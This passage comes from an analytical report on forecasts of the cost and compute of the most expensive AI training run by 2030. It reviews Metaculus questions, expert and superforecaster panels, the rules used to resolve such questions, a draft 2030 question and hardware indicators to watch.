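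Tadepalli therefore disagrees with METR about how much AI assistance contributed to Anthropic's recent acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance, while Tadepalli puts the share below 50 percent after counting the added research compute separately. This estimate is compatible with METR's finding about training compute, because a company can expand its experiments much faster than its final runs. But the argument is based on Anthropic's incentives, and the exponents come from a simple model.

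Efficiency can also make a large run less attractive, because a competitor that learns what works from a frontier model can reproduce the result for much less. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of extracting more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose. Such competition pushes prices down, and Nolan reports that price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026. The loss was small beside revenue growth of more than $5 billion, and Anthropic still increased its spending on computing.

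GPT-5 is the clearest case of efficiency reducing the size of a pretraining run. OpenAI trained a better model with less pretraining compute, yet its data-centre capacity tripled that year. In the top-down formula, cheaper training either raised total spending or did not prevent it from rising, but it lowered the share spent on one run. The Jevons argument therefore supports forecasts of large company budgets better than forecasts of a very expensive single run.

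## Later expert panels and forecasting platforms, and how a 2030 forecast can be settled

Since the 2022 tournament, survey organisers have mostly asked about quantities related to the cost of a training run, such as data-centre capacity or the pace of AI progress. Metaculus, a public forecasting website, has a question about the cost of the largest run by 2030, but few people have answered it, and the highest answer it allows is probably too low.

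### Metaculus on cost and compute

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened in June 2023, closes at the end of 2030 and has attracted 25 forecasters, who predict the cost at four dates. Metaculus resolved the first date at $178 million. The median forecast was somewhat low, at $128 million, but the middle half of the forecast, from $60 million to $214 million, included the result. The resolved figure is near Stanford HAI's $191 million for Gemini Ultra and several times Epoch AI's amortised cost for any model of 2023 or 2024, which suggests that Metaculus used a cloud-rental cost.

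The medians at that point were $379 million and $873 million for the next two dates. For the last date, evidently the end of 2030, the lower quartile was $919 million, and the median and upper quartile were $1 billion, where the range appears to end, so forecasts of $4 billion and $60 billion would have looked the same. Metaculus later showed a value of $734 million, apparently for 2025, about 1.5 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4.

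Forecasts of training compute have a wider range. In Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021), 77 people forecast the compute of the largest run before the question closed in March 2025. Their median for the end of 2030, the last date in the question, was 71.9 million petaFLOPS-days (8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP each), or about 6 × 10²⁷ FLOP. That is twelve times Grok 4's compute. The quartiles were 6 × 10²⁶ and 9.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

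At Grok 4's cost per FLOP, the median run would cost about $6 billion. If price-performance kept improving by a factor of 1.49 a year until the end of 2030, the same run would cost about $700 million. The forecasters did not predict prices here, so their answer is consistent with either cost.

Some related questions have very few forecasters. In June 2026, eight people had answered Metaculus' *Before the first year in which GWP growth exceeds 30%*, on the largest training run before world economic output first grows by more than 30 percent in a year. The estimate was 5.5 × 10³⁰ FLOP, with a range spanning ten orders of magnitude. On the same date, Metaculus users expected the largest models from authoritarian and non-authoritarian countries to differ by only 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2030. That gap is 7 percent of Grok 4's compute and is plausible only if the two sides use almost the same amount.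 The estimate had barely moved since early 2025, before xAI released Grok 4, so most of the 28 forecasters had probably not revisited the question.

### Professional forecasters and the public

In 2022, Metaculus also began a long-range tournament with Our World in Data that included training compute. It recruited about 20 "Pro Forecasters" from the most accurate 2 percent of its users and opened a parallel contest to everyone. Participants forecast 30 measures of human progress for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. The public figures below are Metaculus's aggregate, which gives more weight to users with good records.

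| Year | Professionals' median (FLOP) | Public forecast (FLOP) | Largest known run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 6.5 × 10²⁴ | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | about 5 × 10²⁵ (Gemini Ultra) |
| 2025 | 2.9 × 10²⁵ | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 5 × 10²⁶ (Grok 4) |

The professionals' forecast for 2025 was too low by a factor of 17, and the public's by a factor of about 8. Most of the professionals' error came from their starting point. Their forecast for 2023 was already too low by a factor of nearly 8, and underestimating growth over the next two years multiplied the error by only another 2.2. GPT-4, at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, exceeded both groups' forecasts for 2023, and OpenAI had finished training it two months before the question opened. As in the 2022 tournament, secrecy led forecasters to underestimate the size of existing training runs.

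The professionals expected compute to double about every 10 months for a few years. In the long run, they expected its growth to slow to the rate at which chips' price-performance improves, possibly starting between 2025 and 2040. The cost of the largest run would then stop rising, because better price-performance would offset the growth in compute. If the slowdown began in 2025, the most expensive training run by 2030 would therefore cost about as much as Grok 4.

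The public did better on this question, but two related outcomes on one subject are weak evidence that the public forecasts AI better than professionals do. The Metaculus question *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP) used* (2022) is still open, though the tournament's next date is 2032.

### What the expert panels forecast

In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) surveyed eight experts and ten superforecasters about whether AI that automates AI research would speed up progress. The survey measured progress in "effective compute", which combines the compute used in training with improvements in algorithms. If a new model uses twice the compute of an old one, and better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given result, effective compute is four times as high.

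METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. For example, if it had grown tenfold a year over those six years, it would have to grow a thousandfold a year over the two-year period. The median expert put the probability at 20 percent and the median superforecaster put it at 8 percent.

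These are not forecasts of spending, since a participant could expect a threefold acceleration and no change in how fast training costs rise. Both groups thought the growth of physical compute was unlikely to accelerate much, and that improvements made after pretraining were the most likely source of a speed-up. When METR asked them to suppose that AI already outperformed human researchers on month-long projects, the medians rose to 20.5 and 18 percent, so most of the gap between the groups came from disagreement about whether AI would reach that level. None of these medians is precise, because there were only 18 participants and some of their answers differed by orders of magnitude.

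FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is much larger, with monthly surveys of 339 experts, including highly cited computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and technical staff at AI companies, alongside superforecasters and members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The median expert expected AI to use 7 percent of US electricity by 2030 and annual private investment in AI to reach $260 billion, double the 2024 figure. The investment series mostly counts private deals and may omit companies' internal research and data-centre construction, the spending most relevant to a training run.

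The panel question closest to run cost was about the total capacity of "hyperscale" data centres, those of at least 100 megawatts. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports the answers from late 2025. The median expert expected capacity to grow from 36 GW in 2024 to 92 GW by the end of 2030, while the median superforecaster expected 86 GW and the public 83 GW. The experts' figure implies growth of 17 percent, or about 9 GW, a year. Amodei thought the AI industry was building 10 to 15 GW in 2026, and Europe 2031 forecasts 370 GW of AI data centres by 2031.

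The panel's forecast of 92 GW of hyperscale capacity worldwide could include the 9 GW machine that Pilz and colleagues project, so it does not rule out a $28 billion run. But such a run is harder to imagine because a single cluster would need about a tenth of that capacity.

LEAP's experts have also been too cautious about AI capabilities. In the same survey, they expected the best score on the hardest problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent soon after the survey closed. In an earlier survey, their median forecast for FrontierMath was 75 percent by 2030, which models had passed by September 2026.

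FRI's summaries of LEAP's later surveys contain no forecast of the cost or compute of a training run. The spring 2026 survey covered timelines and the long-term effects of AI. The next covered catastrophic risks (FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*), and the one after that covered health, growth and life satisfaction (FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*).

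### Whether experts and superforecasters still disagree

In 2022, the experts' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run of 2024 was 1.7 times the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for hyperscale capacity was only 7 percent higher than the superforecasters', a difference that FRI could not distinguish from chance. But capacity changes more slowly than training costs, which leaves forecasters less room to disagree.

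Forecasts of AI progress show a clearer change. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the superforecasters' median year for AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80 percent reliability was 2028, compared with the experts' 2030. For artificial general intelligence (AGI), if it arrives before 2100, superforecasters gave 2047 and experts 2050. Four years earlier, superforecasters had considered AGI by 2070 about half as likely as experts did.

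Among LEAP participants who rated AI's impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale in both mid-2025 and spring 2026, superforecasters raised their ratings about twice as much as experts did. But LEAP's experts are different people from the 2022 experts, many of whom specialised in existential risk, and LEAP's broader panel may expect slower progress than that group did. Neither panel's answers show what superforecasters would now say about the cost of a run.

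### Who decides the answer

Whoever settles a 2030 forecast in late 2030 will have to estimate the cost from incomplete disclosures. The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025) is a useful example, although it concerns compute rather than cost. Forecasters give the probability that a model trained with at least 10²⁷ FLOP will appear before June 2027. To settle the question, RAND will rely first on a developer's own statement, then on Epoch AI's estimate, and will consult experts or other research groups if Epoch AI has stopped publishing estimates.

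If a developer releases a model without stating its compute, RAND waits for Epoch AI's estimate and then backdates the result to the model's publication. It ignores Epoch AI's confidence labels, so a "Speculative" estimate counts as much as a confident one. If new evidence shows that a model published before the question opened had already passed 10²⁷ FLOP, RAND will void the question and no forecaster will receive a score. This could happen with Grok 4, which appeared two months before the question opened. Doubling its estimated compute would be enough to void the question, and a revision of that size is well within the uncertainty.

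Epoch AI's database is also the obvious source for settling a cost question, but its largest entry is only the largest known run. Our World in Data's *Computation used to train notable AI models* republishes the compute figures and separates those that developers reported from those that Epoch AI estimated. Question 46 of the 2022 tournament also covers unreleased models, but its expert panel could improve on the database only if companies told the panel about those models.

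A question's resolution can also depend on an official who later has no reason to act. In Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024), forecasters gave a 90 percent chance that the government would identify a model above 10²⁶ FLOP before 2026. Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the executive order that required companies to report such runs. Metaculus' *Amplified forecasting* (2020), an even shorter-lived question, asked users to guess one person's informed prediction of the largest run before 2030 and resolved as "Ambiguous".

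A forecasting question's rules on acceptable evidence can exclude most of the available evidence. *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced*, a market on the play-money betting site Manifold, is about whether a run costing more than $1 billion will be announced by the end of 2026. Its 55 percent probability means little because nobody had traded on it. Its rules allow Epoch AI's calculations if they multiply a disclosed FLOP count by market prices. Developers now seldom disclose FLOP counts, so a strict reading of the rules would exclude an estimate like the one for Grok 4.

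The question must also define cost. By the end of 2024, the record cost of a training run was $191 million at rental prices but $50 million when amortised. The superforecasters' range for that date had an upper end of $70 million, so it was far too low by the first measure but correct by the second.

### A draft question for 2030

A better question would be "How much will the computing for the most expensive AI training run completed by 31 December 2030 cost, in 2025 US dollars?" This wording would settle most disputes.

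| Issue | Rule |
|---|---|
| Extent of a run | All training of one model up to its first release, including reinforcement learning and pauses; training after a release starts a new run |
| Exclusions | Separate experiments, salaries and text written by other models |
| Cost | Chip-hours times the hourly price of a three-year rental when the run began |
| Models | Released or unreleased, from any country |
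| Order of evidence | Developer's published chip-hours, then Epoch AI's estimate, then the median of a five-person panel |
| Missing disclosure | The panel estimates any undisclosed run that may be the largest, and may use confidential data |
| Revisions | The best estimate on 31 December 2031 is final |
| Range of answers | $100 million to $10 trillion, on a logarithmic scale |

The year's delay gives Epoch AI time to estimate the training cost of models released in late 2030. Information leaked after that year does not change the result. Three-year rental prices make it possible to use the same method for a company that rents Nvidia chips and for Google, which uses its own chips and also rents them out.

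The first rule can change the answer to a forecasting question. Suppose a company pretrains a model on 1 million chips for 120 days, spends a month testing it, and then applies reinforcement learning on 1.5 million chips for 150 days. At $2 per chip-hour, pretraining costs $5.8 billion and reinforcement learning $10.8 billion. Under the draft rules, the run costs $16.6 billion. Someone who reads "training run" as one continuous process would count the stages separately, making the largest run $10.8 billion. Both readings are reasonable, but they give opposite answers to the question of whether any run will cost more than $15 billion.

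### Indicators to watch before 2030

The record training cost will be informative by the end of 2027. From Grok 4's $490 million, it would reach about $1.6 billion by then if it grew 1.6 times a year, $4.4 billion at 2.4 times and $11 billion at 3.5 times. Even an estimate with a twofold error would help distinguish the slowest path from the fastest. A record still at $490 million would be harder to interpret, since it could mean either that developers were keeping costs secret or that growth had really paused.

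Outsiders can observe data centres more easily than training runs. Epoch AI finds that the power capacity of the largest AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and puts the current record, xAI's Colossus 2, at about 950 megawatts. To reach 9 gigawatts by June 2030, the record capacity would have to double roughly every 13 months from the end of 2026. A slower pace would make a run of that size at a single site less likely, though a company could still combine several sites.

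Chip deliveries give an earlier signal of total capacity. Epoch AI's *Publications* page lists an estimate that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU chips in the third quarter of 2026. By that estimate, the shipments equaled 2 million H100s and had twice the computing power of the previous quarter's. Together, those chips could in principle supply the 246 million chip-hours of Grok 4's training in about five days. If the largest runs stayed at Grok 4's size, a hardware shortage would therefore be a poor explanation.

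Run length affects cost more directly. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* projects that if run length keeps growing at its recent rate, the longest frontier runs will last a full year by about 2029, with a 90 percent interval from 2026 to 2036. Epoch AI considers runs longer than a year unlikely under current conditions, so this source of cost growth may end before 2030.

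Another limit to watch is the share of the world's AI chips that the leading developers use, because their use can grow faster than the supply only while that share rises. Epoch AI judged in 2026 that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories of Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI chips.

The most useful disclosure would be the share of research compute that a company uses for final training runs. One new figure from Anthropic or OpenAI would narrow the range of cost forecasts for 2030 more than another year of data on total spending.
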